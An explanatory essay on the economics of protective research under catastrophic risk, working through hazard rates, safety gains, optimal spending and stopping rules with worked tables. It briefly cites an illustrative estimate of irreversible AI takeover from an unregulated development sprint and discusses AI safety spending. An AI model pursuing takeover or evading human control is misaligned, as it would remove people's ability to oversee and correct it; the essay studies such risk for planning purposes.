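# Does research on a protective breakthrough lose value when a catastrophe may come first?

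## What is the planner deciding, and how is the danger measured?

Some research aims at a technology that would end or reduce a catastrophic danger, such as a way to deflect large asteroids, a vaccine platform fast enough to stop an engineered plague, or a reliable method of keeping advanced AI systems under human control. This research takes years, and the catastrophe may come first. Economists and philosophers who work on long-run risk have therefore asked how the size of the danger affects the value of the research. Greater danger makes the technology more valuable but less likely to arrive in time, and which effect is larger is not obvious.

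The planner is a government, a foundation or anyone else who spends money on behalf of the whole society. It can pay for a project that will deliver a protective technology in 20 years. If the chance of disaster is about 1 percent a year, the project has roughly an 82 percent chance of finishing in a world that can still use it. If the yearly danger is 10 percent, that chance drops to about 14 percent, though a world in that much danger also needs the technology much more.

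"Disaster" here means a catastrophe as Cropper (1976) defined it in *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects*, an uncertain event that reduces society's consumption, and with it society's welfare, to zero. If the event is also irreversible, it ends the planner's future at an unknown date. Human extinction is the clearest case. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, also include any equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. Total loss is a strong assumption, since most disasters leave survivors and something worth having, but it simplifies the arithmetic.

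### The hazard rate

The basic measure of danger is the hazard rate, λ, which is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. The definition includes this condition because an event that ends everything can happen only once, so the risk in year 15 applies only if the world survives to year 15.

Tsur and Zemel (2012), in *Dynamic and stochastic analysis of environmental and natural resources*, give the formal version. Over a very short interval, the hazard rate times the length of the interval equals the probability that the catastrophe falls inside it, conditional on survival up to its start. If S(t) is the probability of surviving to date t, then S shrinks at the rate λS, and with a constant hazard this gives

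S(t) = e^(−λt).

For the 20-year project with a hazard of 1 percent a year, the chance of surviving is e^(−0.2), the 82 percent above. When the hazard changes over time, the planner adds it up over the period to get the cumulative hazard, H, and the chance of surviving is e^(−H).

If the cumulative hazard is H, the probability of surviving is e^(−H). The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a proposal for regulating AI companies, gives the example of a rule that each company must incur less than 1 percent existential risk per month. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model that takes up this proposal, works out what such a figure means over a year. Twelve months at 0.01 a month add up to H = 0.12, which gives an 88.7 percent chance of survival and about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is less than 12 percent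 because the sum also counts risk in months after a catastrophe would already have happened. The gap widens as the hazard grows. At 10 percent a year for 20 years, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of catastrophe is 86 percent.

Hazards add across sources as well as across time. If three companies each create a hazard of 1 percent a month, the world faces a hazard of 3 percent a month, which gives about a 30 percent chance of catastrophe over a year.

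A probability can also be converted back into a hazard. The AI Futures Project supposes, as an example it calls highly uncertain, that an unregulated 18-month sprint to AI that outperforms top human experts would carry a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. That is a cumulative hazard of about 1.39, or an average of nearly 8 percent a month. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019) that puts the hazard of human extinction from natural causes below one in 870,000 per year, which comes to about 0.002 percent at most over 20 years. The ratio between the two figures is unreliable because the first is a judgement made for illustration and the second is an upper bound inferred from the historical record. Still, a planner might plausibly face a hazard almost anywhere in that range, and a rule that holds for asteroids may well fail for a catastrophe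 that could happen next year.

### What a surviving world is worth

To work out what protection is worth, the planner needs a value for the world being protected. Let u be the flow value, which is the value of one year of a surviving world, and let r be the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the planner discounts future value for reasons other than the catastrophe. For example, later generations may be richer, so an extra dollar would benefit them less.

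In a perfectly safe world the total is the sum of u·e^(−rt) over all future dates, which comes to u/r. With a constant hazard, the planner receives the value at date t only if the world gets that far, so each term also carries the survival probability e^(−λt). The two exponentials combine into e^(−(r+λ)t), and the total is

value of the world = u/(r + λ).

The hazard rate enters this formula exactly as the discount rate does. A planner who discounts at 2 percent and faces a 1 percent hazard values the future just as a planner in a safe world would at 3 percent. Tsur and Zemel find the same substitution in a far more general model of resource management, and Cropper points out in a footnote that it is a familiar result for problems with an uncertain end date, citing Yaari's 1965 work on how people plan when they do not know how long they will live. (Hence the idea of extinction risk as a source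 of impatience, which Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, investigate.)

With u set to 1 and r at 2 percent, a future without any hazard is worth 50. A hazard of 1 percent a year, which many people would call small, lowers that value by a third, to 33.3. A hazard of 10 percent a year lowers it to 8.3.

Although the hazard rate λ resembles the discount rate r, a technology can lower only λ, because λ describes the world and r describes how the planner weighs time. The value of protective research depends on this difference.

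### The breakthrough and the safety gain

Here, a breakthrough is a technology that removes all or part of the hazard from the day it arrives. The lead time, T, is the number of years from the start of the research to the breakthrough, which is 20 in the running case. The safety gain, Δ, is the value of the world with the breakthrough minus its value without it, measured at the date of arrival.

If the breakthrough removes the whole hazard, the world is worth u/r from that date on. Without it, the world would have gone on being worth u/(r + λ). So

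Δ = u/r − u/(r + λ) = uλ / (r(r + λ)).

The second form comes from putting both fractions over a common denominator. The safety gain is 16.7 at a 1 percent hazard and 41.7 at 10 percent. The gain can never exceed u/r, which is 50 here, because u/r is the full value of a safe future. Dividing Δ by u/r gives λ/(r + λ), the share of that value that the hazard was destroying.

| Hazard per year | Value of the world without the breakthrough | Safety gain Δ | Chance of surviving the 20-year lead time |
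|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 33.3 | 16.7 | 82% |
| 10% | 8.3 | 41.7 | 14% |

The last two columns move in opposite directions, which is the planner's basic difficulty. The research improves safety only if the world survives the lead time, but the planner has to pay for it now.

These figures depend heavily on the discount rate, r. Raising r from 2 to 5 percent cuts the safety gain at a 1 percent hazard from 16.7 to 3.3, even though the danger and the technology stay the same. Two planners who agree on every fact about a threat can therefore disagree widely about how much removing it is worth if they use different discount rates.

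The set-up is also simpler than real research because the breakthrough arrives on a known date and works at once. Gan instead models safety research as building a stock of knowledge. Each additional ln 2 units of knowledge halves the remaining hazard, so protection grows gradually and is never total. The all-or-nothing version is easier to reason about, and it isolates the conflict between the breakthrough arriving in time and being worth having.

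### Danger from waiting and danger from moving

The formulas above assume that danger builds up over time, which fits some threats better than others. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk, also called transition risk. State risk accumulates with the time spent at a given level of technology. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid strike, which is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029 if nobody can deflect the asteroid. Step risk comes from moving to a new level of technology, however long the move takes.

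In Gan's model, step risk comes from training a more powerful AI model, whose properties nobody yet knows, and state risk comes from having the current AI model in use. Slowing development spreads the same steps over more months, so it adds state risk without changing the step risk. The λ in u/(r + λ) is a state risk. A planner who faces mainly step risk can't use that formula to calculate how much value a delay loses, because waiting at the present level adds nothing to the danger.

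### Where the money goes instead

A planner who cuts research must also decide where to spend the money instead. It can go to consumption, which people enjoy now; to a safeguard, which lowers the hazard immediately without a breakthrough; or to other research.

Models of catastrophe usually have the planner trade consumption for safety. In Cropper's model, society splits a fixed total between consuming nuclear energy, which adds to a stock of radioactive waste, and spending on pollution control, which reduces it. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the planner gives up some of the consumption that current technology allows to lower the hazard, for instance by banning a risky production process or paying for pandemic detection.

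A second paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), makes the constraint explicit for an AI company. Each unit of computing power goes to one of three uses: research that makes models more capable, research that makes them safer, or serving customers. The starting split is 50, 5 and 45 percent. Computing power for more safety research must come from one of the other two shares. If it comes from serving customers, every new capability still arrives on its original date. If it comes from capability research, development slows, which leaves more time for safety knowledge to build before each new capability arrives but also lengthens the exposure to state risk.

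Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, show how large such a shift might be. Their illustrative company cuts capability research from 64 to 19 percent of its computing power. Most of the difference goes to customers, whose share rises from 19 to 51 percent. Safeguard classifiers and research on things other than capabilities each rise from 4 to 11 percent. This company is cutting the research that creates the danger, but a planner who wants to cut protective research should likewise be able to say where the money would go.

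Where the money goes matters because danger affects some uses of it differently from others. A project to cure a common disease in 20 years has the same 82 or 14 percent chance of finishing in a surviving world, but greater danger doesn't make the cure more valuable. Protective research can therefore lose value as the hazard rises and still become more valuable relative to other long projects. It may not gain relative to a safeguard that works from the first day, or to consumption this year.

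### Origins of the question

The mathematics came from the economics of natural resources. In the mid-1970s several economists studied plans that might end at an unknown date, but they had different events in mind. In their survey, Tsur and Zemel cite Dasgupta and Heal (1974) for the arrival of a technology that makes a scarce resource unnecessary, Long (1975) for the nationalisation of a mine, and Cropper for environmental catastrophe. The breakthrough and the catastrophe thus entered the literature within two years of each other, and the same variable, the unknown end date, was used for both.

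Cropper's examples were radioactive waste, damage to the ozone layer from aerosols and supersonic aircraft, and the exhaustion of a resource whose reserves are unknown. The model of exhaustion assumes that no substitute exists. Cropper concedes in a footnote that substitutes may turn up, but adds that society might use up the resource before anyone discovers them. This raises the question of whether the breakthrough or the catastrophe comes first, which the paper does not explore. Clarke and Reed (1994), in *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse*, studied an irreversible collapse whose risk never falls as pollution builds up, and asked how much a society should consume and pollute in the long run. By 2021, the economics literature on environmental catastrophe was large enough for Tsur and Zemel to survey it in *Resource Management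 Under Catastrophic Threats*.

Writers on existential risk, including Derek Parfit, Carl Sagan and later Toby Ord, came to the problem through concern for the survival of civilisation as a whole. They considered the possibility that the present is a "time of perils", dangerous but temporary. Trammell and Aschenbrenner express that idea in terms of the hazard rate. Very long-run survival is possible only if the cumulative hazard stays finite, and a constant hazard, however small, adds up without limit. On that view, something must eventually bring the hazard down towards zero for civilisation to survive, and a protective breakthrough is an obvious candidate.

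More recently, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers when people now alive should want superintelligent AI to be developed, given that safety methods improve with time. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In this comparison, both developing the AI and delaying it are dangerous.

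## Does greater danger lower or raise the value of research?

Growiec and Prettner argue that greater danger lowers the value of research. People who believe that humanity may soon go extinct have less reason to care about the distant future, so they become less willing to pay for anything whose benefits come later, including protection against extinction. Growiec and Prettner call this a paradox and offer it as one reason societies spend so little on preventing climate change, pandemics and AI disasters. But adding a catastrophe to a standard model of research, in which success can come at any moment, gives the opposite result, and the planner should spend more each year when the world is more dangerous. The results differ because Growiec and Prettner hold the hazard fixed, whereas successful research in the other model removes it.

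### Extinction risk and impatience

In Growiec and Prettner's model, humanity goes extinct each year with probability M. If humanity survives, each person dies that year with probability m, whatever their age. Nobody discounts the future for any other reason. The important quantity is the discount factor, the weight a person should give to consumption next year relative to the same consumption now.

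A selfish person enjoys next year's consumption only if both they and humanity survive, so their discount factor is (1 − M)(1 − m). They therefore care about a risk of extinction exactly as much as an equal risk of a fatal heart attack.

The result changes for someone who values their descendants' consumption as much as their own. If the family has children at rate b, its size is multiplied by (1 + b)(1 − m) each year, and its discount factor is (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b). When births replace deaths, (1 − m)(1 + b) equals 1 and only 1 − M remains. Individual deaths come at different times, so there is always someone to consume in place of those who have died. Extinction kills the children together with their parents, so no birth rate can offset M.

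Society has the same discount factor as the family in the long run. Growiec and Prettner also try a "selfish gene" version, in which a child carries only about half of a parent's genes, so replacement births only partly hedge against death. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, reflects that loss.

| Whose welfare counts | Discount factor | With a constant population |
|---|---|---|
| A selfish person | (1 − M)(1 − m) | (1 − M)(1 − m) |
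| A family line | (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b) | 1 − M |
| Society, in the long run | (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b) | 1 − M |
| A genetic lineage | (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b)^α | (1 − M)(1 − m)^(1−α) |

Suppose m is 1.25 percent, which gives a life expectancy of about 80 years, and M is 1 percent. With a constant population, society gives consumption 50 years ahead a weight of 0.61. If M doubles, that weight falls to 0.36. If m doubles instead and births keep pace, the weight stays at 0.61.

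Growiec and Prettner conclude that a higher estimate of M makes people more impatient, at least as much as a higher estimate of their own mortality does. They see a vicious circle, since impatient societies invest less in safety, which raises the danger and makes them more impatient still. Impatience depends on the risk people believe they face, so a campaign that convinces the public that extinction is likely could backfire.

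They concede one exception for particular interventions that people believe would lower the extinction risk, such as a pause in developing dangerous AI capabilities or investment in certain lines of safety research. People can approve such an intervention and lower their estimate of M at the same time.

### Danger that the spending leaves in place

That exception covers protective research almost by definition. In Growiec and Prettner's calculations, M stays the same at every date whatever anyone spends, so the paradox applies to projects that don't change the hazard. At a discount rate of 2 percent, a project that adds 1 percent to the flow value u from today onwards is worth 0.33 when the hazard is 1 percent a year and only 0.08 when it is 10 percent. Removing the hazard today brings the full safety gain, which is 16.7 in the safer world and 41.7 in the more dangerous one. The discount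 rate is the same in both calculations. Protection is worth more in the more dangerous world because the unprotected future is worth less there.

Most research resembles the first project. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) estimates that, if no period of technological danger is coming, a year of science does 331 times as much good as giving the same money to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The return falls as the yearly danger rises, partly because people are less likely to live to benefit from the results.

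Resource economists had already separated the two effects. *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts* (Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener, 2010) considers a manager who harvests a fish stock that may collapse. If the hazard rate is fixed whatever the manager does, the manager should add it to the discount rate and fish more heavily. With the paper's illustrative growth curve and a 2 percent discount rate, a 10 percent hazard lowers the optimal stock from 49 to 44 percent of its natural maximum. But if a larger stock makes collapse less likely, the manager also has a reason to fish less, and the net effect can go either way. *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control* (de Zeeuw and Zemel, 2012) reports the same pattern in its review of pollution models where the catastrophe destroys everything. A fixed hazard leads to more pollution, but the effect is ambiguous when pollution raises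 the hazard. None of these models includes research, so managers can reduce the danger only by fishing or polluting less.

Even with a fixed hazard, the paradox arises only if the catastrophe destroys what the planner is saving. Polasky and colleagues also consider an event that slows the growth of the fish stock but leaves the existing fish alive. A fixed hazard of that event does not change the best harvest.

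Growiec and Prettner's earlier paper, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), shows how much the exception matters. It compares a future with risky AI to one in which society gives up a fixed fraction of consumption every year, forever, and avoids the disaster for certain. Even on the AI researcher Yann LeCun's low risk estimates, their planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption a year. Growiec and Prettner thus find a very strong incentive to prevent extinction when spending removes the risk and a weak one when it leaves the risk unchanged.

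The paradox also seems a poor explanation of why governments spend so little today. Growiec and Prettner observe that politicians behave as if M were close to zero, in which case extinction risk adds almost nothing to their impatience. The argument works better as a warning about a public that takes the danger seriously but doubts that anything will reduce it.

### Research that can succeed at any moment

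Now suppose the planner spends x a year on research, which gives a chance h(x) per year of producing the breakthrough. More spending raises h(x), but each extra unit adds less than the one before. The spending continues until either the breakthrough or the catastrophe comes.

Let V1 be the value of the world with the breakthrough and V0 its value without it, while the research goes on. The difference V1 − V0 is the safety gain, and V1 is u/r, or 50, if the breakthrough removes the whole hazard. V0 has to satisfy a balance between what the planner requires from the future and what the planner can expect to get:

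rV0 = u − x + h(x)(V1 − V0) − λV0.

The left side is the yearly return that V0 must earn at the discount rate r. On the right, the planner receives u and pays x. At rate h(x) the breakthrough arrives and adds V1 − V0, and at rate λ the catastrophe destroys V0. Solving for V0 gives

V0 = (u − x + h(x)V1) / (r + λ + h(x)).

To find the best x, consider one more unit of spending. It costs 1 and raises the yearly chance of success by h′(x), the slope of h at that point. Each success is worth V1 − V0. The planner should keep adding money until the last unit only just pays for itself, which happens when

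h′(x)(V1 − V0) = 1.

Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Optimal Dynamic R&D Programs*, derive a more general version of this rule for a firm pursuing a prize, with no risk of catastrophe. Their version has an extra term for the value of progress so far. When past research does not change the odds of success, that term is zero and the rule reduces to the condition above.

The effect of danger follows in a few steps. V1 does not depend on λ, because the breakthrough ends the hazard. For any given level of spending, a higher λ raises the denominator of V0 and leaves the numerator alone, so V0 falls. It falls at every level of spending, and therefore at the best one too. The safety gain V1 − V0 grows, and h′(x) has to shrink for the product to stay at 1. Since each extra unit of spending adds less than the one before, a smaller slope means more spending. Greater danger therefore raises x. (A breakthrough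 that leaves part of the hazard in place has a V1 that also falls with the danger, and the result may then fail.)

The planner's poor chance of surviving does not lower x, because money spent this month buys a chance of success this month, while the world is still there to use it. If the research fails, the planner faces the same choice again next month. Grossman and Shapiro point out that in such models nothing changes until someone succeeds, so a firm has no reason to alter its spending over time.

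This is also the model's least realistic feature, since most research builds on earlier work. Grossman and Shapiro study a project that requires a known amount of progress before it yields any return, and find that a higher discount rate lowers spending at the start and raises it near the end. A hazard acts like a discount rate, so danger could well discourage the early years of a long project. With a fixed lead time, greater danger can even make the project not worth starting.

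### Yearly spending, total spending and the chance of success

For a worked example, let r be 2 percent, let u be 1 and let h(x) = 0.01√x. If the planner spent the whole of u on research, the chance of a breakthrough would be about 1 percent a year, and a quarter of that spending would give half the chance. These figures are an illustration and describe no real research programme. The slope of h is 0.005/√x, so the condition for the best spending becomes

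√x = 0.005(V1 − V0).

At a hazard of 10 percent a year, this condition and the formula for V0 together give V0 = 8.7. The safety gain is then 41.3 and √x is 0.207, so the planner spends 4.3 percent of u each year. The table adds a much lower and a much higher hazard. (A hazard of 100 percent a year still leaves a 37 percent chance of surviving the year.)

| Hazard per year | Safety gain V1 − V0 | Yearly spending, share of u | Expected total spending, in years of u | Chance that the breakthrough comes first |
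|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.4 | 0.7% | 0.62 | 8% |
| 10% | 41.3 | 4.3% | 0.42 | 2% |
| 100% | 49.0 | 6.0% | 0.06 | 0.2% |

Yearly spending rises with the danger throughout the table, but it levels off. The safety gain stays below 50, so the planner in this example never spends more than 6.25 percent of u.

The chance of success falls as the hazard rises. When two events each arrive at a constant rate, the chance that one comes first is its rate divided by the sum of both rates. For a breakthrough with rate h and a catastrophe with rate λ, this is h/(h + λ). *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) uses the same formula for firms that compete to invent something. Between the top and bottom rows, the hazard rises a hundredfold while spending rises about ninefold. Because of diminishing returns, the extra spending only triples the yearly chance of a breakthrough, from 0.08 to 0.24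 percent.

Expected total spending depends on both the yearly cost of the research and how long it lasts. With a hazard of 1 percent, the programme runs for about 92 years on average before the breakthrough or the catastrophe ends it. With a hazard of 10 percent it runs for about 10 years, and with 100 percent for about one. The planner in the most dangerous world therefore spends by far the least in total, despite spending the most each year.

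That planner is right to give up 6 percent of everything each year for a programme that will almost certainly fail. A yearly success chance of 0.24 percent times a safety gain of 49 comes to 0.12, which is twice the yearly cost. Spending can therefore be worthwhile even when success is unlikely, and a large yearly budget does not mean that the world is likely to be saved.

The "value of research" could also mean the planner's gain from having the whole programme rather than no research at all. This gain is V0 minus u/(r + λ), which is 0.23 years of u at a 1 percent hazard, 0.36 at 10 percent and 0.06 at 100 percent. It peaks at about 0.45 when the hazard is around 4 percent. So the programme as a whole becomes less valuable in a very dangerous world, even though the planner's best response there is to spend more on it this year.

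Greater danger doesn't make research worth funding either if the research is too unproductive. With h(x) = 0.01√x, the first small sums are extremely productive, so the planner always spends something. Suppose instead that even the first unit of spending adds less than 0.02 to the yearly chance of success. Success is never worth more than 50, so that unit always costs more than it returns, however great the danger.

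### When the planner pays up front

The result also depends on when the planner pays. Loury assumed that each firm commits its research money at the start, and found that each firm invests less as the number of rivals grows. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, kept most of the model but had firms pay a running cost that stops as soon as anyone succeeds. They found that each firm instead spends more as the number of rivals grows.

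A rival's success ends the race for a firm much as a catastrophe ends the planner's future. If u is zero, the formula for V0 becomes Lee and Wilde's formula for a firm's expected profit before fixed costs, with the rivals' combined chance of success replacing λ. A firm with a running cost gives up little by trying harder now if the race will probably end soon anyway, because the cost stops when the race does, whereas a firm that pays at the start loses its money even if a rival wins the next day.

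The same change affects the planner's choice. Suppose a single payment X on the first day buys a success rate of 0.01√X for as long as the world lasts. The best payment is about 1.8 years of u at a 1 percent hazard. It rises to almost 2.9 at around 4 percent, then falls to 1.9 at 10 percent and only 0.06 at 100 percent. A planner in extreme danger should therefore be more willing to pay salaries than to build a laboratory whose cost would take decades to recover.

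### Jones's estimates for AI

These examples show the direction of the effect but not how much a real society should spend. Jones (2025) offers figures for AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He starts from the value of about $10 million that US agencies put on a life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US GDP per head. For comparison, the United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP in its response to Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

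In Jones's model, a representative person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk over T years. At the end of that period humanity goes extinct with some probability, and otherwise the danger is over. In the baseline, T is 10 and the risk is 1 percent if nobody spends anything. Spending one year's GDP would lower the risk to 0.75 percent, and unlimited spending would lower it to 0.5 percent. The person gives no weight to future generations. As in the research model, spending is optimal when the expected value from survival added by the last dollar equals the value of the consumption given up.

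In the baseline, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for 10 years, which still leaves a risk of 0.67 percent. The best share rises with the danger here too, from 8.3 percent of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5 percent to 23.2 percent if it is 2 percent. Better methods can lower the share. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80 percent of the removable risk instead of 50 percent, the best share falls to 12.5 percent, because less money is needed to reduce the risk.

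Because the inputs are uncertain, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. The risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, and the share of it that spending could remove ranged from none to all. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP but was zero in 33.1 percent of the runs. When Jones raised the maximum risk to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP, and the share of runs in which it was best to spend nothing fell to 12.8 percent.

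In Jones's model, the zeros occur when the product of three numbers is below 1, which means that even the first dollar would be wasted. The numbers are the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, the length of the period in years, and the expected value of the lives at stake in the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the product would be 0.3, and the person should spend nothing.

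The weakest input is the effectiveness of the spending. As Gan observes, nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard, so Jones's baseline figure is an assumption, and 15.8 percent is hard to take as a target. In slides from August 2025, Jones makes the more modest claim that spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, or $100 billion, is easy to justify. In a later interview for Stanford's business school, he told Gilson (2026) that he could not give the exact number but that it was far above current spending.

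The same slides suggest including Growiec and Prettner's effect in the model by counting other dangers, such as nuclear war or an asteroid impact, in the discount factor. These dangers would make surviving the AI risk worth less, and so reduce what the person should spend on it. Danger from AI itself raises that spending, because the money can reduce the danger.

In Jones's model, the best share of GDP to spend each year rises slightly, from 15.8 to 16.9 percent, when the risk is 5 years away instead of 10. It falls to 10.2 percent when the risk is 20 years away. But a longer period has more years of spending, so the total comes to about 0.8 years of GDP over 5 years, 1.6 over 10 and 2.0 over 20. A nearer danger therefore raises yearly spending and lowers the total, as in the research model, although the date of the danger is fixed in Jones's model.

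That fixed date also means that no disaster can strike while people are still spending the money, so a dollar spent in the last year protects as well as a dollar spent in the first. For a risk of 1 percent over a decade, the chance that the world ends before the research is finished is too small to matter much. A delay before the research takes effect matters more. If the risk were spread evenly over the 10 years and the spending took 5 years to have any effect, it would come too late for half of the danger, and the best share would fall to roughly the 8.3 percent that Jones finds for half the risk. The assumption that research finishes in time fails completely for a danger like the AI Futures Project's example of a 75 percent risk over 18 months, because most of the risk could fall before the research had produced a result.

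## When is it too late to start, and when should a planner stop?

Greater danger justifies more spending on research that can succeed at any moment, but most research needs years of work before it can succeed. If a vaccine platform takes 20 years to build, a catastrophe in year 19 makes the effort useless. When research has a fixed lead time, greater danger raises its value up to a point, then lowers it until the project is no longer worth starting.

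### The rise and fall of a project's value

Suppose the research is certain to succeed after T years if the world lasts that long. On that date the planner receives the safety gain, Δ. Discounting Δ over T years at the combined rate r + λ gives

value of the project = e^(−(r+λ)T) · uλ / (r(r + λ)).

A project with only a 10 percent chance of working is worth a tenth of this, so the formula gives the value per unit of success probability. With r at 2 percent, u at 1 and a lead time of 20 years, it gives these figures:

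| Hazard per year | Safety gain Δ | Chance of surviving 20 years | Value of the project today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 82% | 9.1 |
| 2.3% | 26.7 | 63% | 11.3 |
| 10% | 41.7 | 14% | 3.8 |
| 20% | 45.5 | 2% | 0.6 |

(Each value is the product of the two columns before it and 0.67, the discount for a 20-year wait.)

As the hazard rises, the project's value eventually starts to fall because the safety gain levels off while the chance of surviving keeps shrinking. Each extra 0.1 percentage points of hazard cuts the chance of surviving 20 years by about 2 percent of its previous level. Starting from a hazard of 1 percent, that increase also raises the safety gain by more than 6 percent, so the project becomes more valuable. At a starting hazard of 10 percent, the danger is already destroying most of the future's value, so the safety gain rises by less than 0.2 percent, too little to offset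 the lower chance of surviving.

The peak comes where the two percentage effects cancel. For a small rise in λ, the chance of surviving falls in proportion to T, and the safety gain rises in proportion to 1/λ − 1/(r + λ), which equals r/(λ(r + λ)). Setting this equal to T gives

λ² + rλ = r/T.

At a discount rate of 2 percent, the value of protective research peaks at a hazard of 1.2 percent a year for a 50-year project, 2.3 percent for a 20-year project and 5.4 percent for a 5-year project. The hazards from asteroids and other natural dangers are far lower, so a planner who learns that one of these dangers is twice as likely as thought should value research against it about twice as much. But if a hazard of 10 percent a year doubles, a 20-year project loses 85 percent of its value.

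The position of the peak also depends on the planner's patience. For a 20-year project, a discount rate of 5 percent raises the peak to a hazard of 3.1 percent, and a discount rate of 0.1 percent lowers it to 0.7 percent. Patient planners value the project far more at every level of danger, but their peak comes at a lower hazard because, at the 0.1 percent rate, even a hazard of 0.7 percent destroys almost nine-tenths of the future's value. A greater hazard can then add little to the gain from safety, and it still lowers the chance of surviving until the project is finished.

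### The longest project worth starting

So far the research has cost nothing. Now suppose it costs k a year for as long as the work and the world both last. The expected cost, discounted to today, is k(1 − e^(−(r+λ)T))/(r + λ). The project is worth starting if its value is at least that much. Multiplying both sides by r + λ and collecting terms turns the break-even condition into

e^(−(r+λ)T) · (uλ/r + k) = k,

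and solving for T gives the longest project worth starting:

T_max = ln(1 + uλ/(rk)) / (r + λ).

The hazard appears in this formula's numerator because it makes the breakthrough more worth having, and in the denominator because it makes the wait more dangerous. The next table is for a very expensive project, one that costs a tenth of what a year of the surviving world is worth (k = 0.1).

| Hazard per year | Longest project worth starting | Chance of surviving until it finishes |
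|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19 years | 98% |
| 1% | 60 years | 55% |
| 10% | 33 years | 4% |
| 20% | 21 years | 1.5% |
| 50% | 11 years | 0.5% |

At this cost, the longest project worth starting takes about 61 years, when the hazard is near 1.5 percent. The limit is shorter at higher or lower hazards. Projects in the lower rows are very unlikely to succeed, but the benefit of success is large enough to justify starting them. At a hazard of 10 percent, for example, a 33-year project has about a 4 percent chance of finishing before a catastrophe. The expected cost is also well below the full cost, since the planner will probably not survive to pay most of it.

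Making the research cheaper extends the limit on the permissible wait only slowly, because the limit depends on the logarithm of the cost. At a hazard of 10 percent, cutting the yearly cost a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 0.001, slightly more than doubles the limit, from 33 years to 71. A lower chance of success shortens the limit in the same way. If the project has only a 10 percent chance of working, and the planner finds out only at the end, the limit at a cost of 0.1 falls from 33 years to 15.

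The AI Futures Project's example of a 75 percent risk over 18 months corresponds to a hazard rate of about 92 percent a year. If that rate continued, projects of up to six and a half years would still pass the formula's test, although the chance of finishing one that long would be about 1 in 400. T_max is lenient because it compares research only with consumption. A planner who could buy something that worked sooner should reject many projects that pass.

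### Too little danger and too much

A project of a given length is worth starting only if the hazard lies between two limits. Below the lower one, the world is safe enough that the technology doesn't repay its cost. Above the upper one, the catastrophe will probably come first. With a cost of 0.1 a year, the limits are:

| Years of work left | Lowest hazard that justifies the project | Highest hazard that justifies it |
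|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.3% | 7% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 21% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 54% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 127% |

(A hazard of 127 percent a year means a 72 percent chance of catastrophe within the year.)

The table also applies to stopping, because the formula doesn't include money already spent. At any date, the planner can treat the rest of the project as a new project whose lead time is the time left to finish it. If the hazard and the schedule stay as expected, a project worth starting is always worth finishing, because the remaining time shrinks while T_max stays the same.

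If the hazard rises, the planner should drop the project when its remaining time is longer than the new T_max. With 20 years of work left, the planner should stop if the hazard reaches about 21 percent a year. With 10 years left, the threshold is 54 percent, and with 5 years left, hardly any plausible hazard would justify stopping. A 30-year project is therefore not worth starting at a hazard of 20 percent, but a planner who began it when the hazard was lower and has 10 years left should continue at that hazard.

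A lower estimate of the danger can also justify stopping. Suppose astronomers put the risk of an asteroid strike at 1 percent a year, then learn that it is 0.01 percent. A half-finished deflection system at this price is no longer worth completing, even though it is now more likely to be finished in time.

The stopping rule depends on an honest estimate of the remaining work, which is hard to get because people who run a project have a strong incentive to report that it is nearly done. A project that has been reported as five years from completion for the past decade does not belong in the bottom row of the table. At a hazard of 50 percent, the planner should continue with 10 years of work left but stop with 12, so a two-year error in the estimate can reverse the decision.

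### Paying to finish sooner

The planner may also be able to shorten the wait by hiring more people, building test facilities early or trying several methods at once. The value of finishing a year sooner comes from the rate at which the project's value falls as T grows. Differentiating the formula with respect to T gives, for each year saved,

e^(−(r+λ)T) · uλ/r.

The last part of the expression, uλ/r, is the annual chance of catastrophe, λ, multiplied by the value of a safe future, u/r. If the breakthrough arrives a year earlier, the world faces the risk of losing that future for one year less. The first part of the expression accounts for the time until the breakthrough and the chance that the world doesn't survive until then.

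This expression peaks at λ = 1/T, which is 5 percent a year for a 20-year project. The project's value peaks at 2.3 percent. Between those two rates, a higher hazard lowers the project's value but raises the value of finishing sooner. If the hazard rises from 2.3 to 5 percent, the project's value falls from 11.3 to 8.8, while the value of saving a year rises from 0.49 to 0.62. Saving a year is worth 0.45 at 10 percent and only 0.12 at 20 percent, where the world is unlikely to last even 10 years and cutting a 20-year wait by one year hardly helps.

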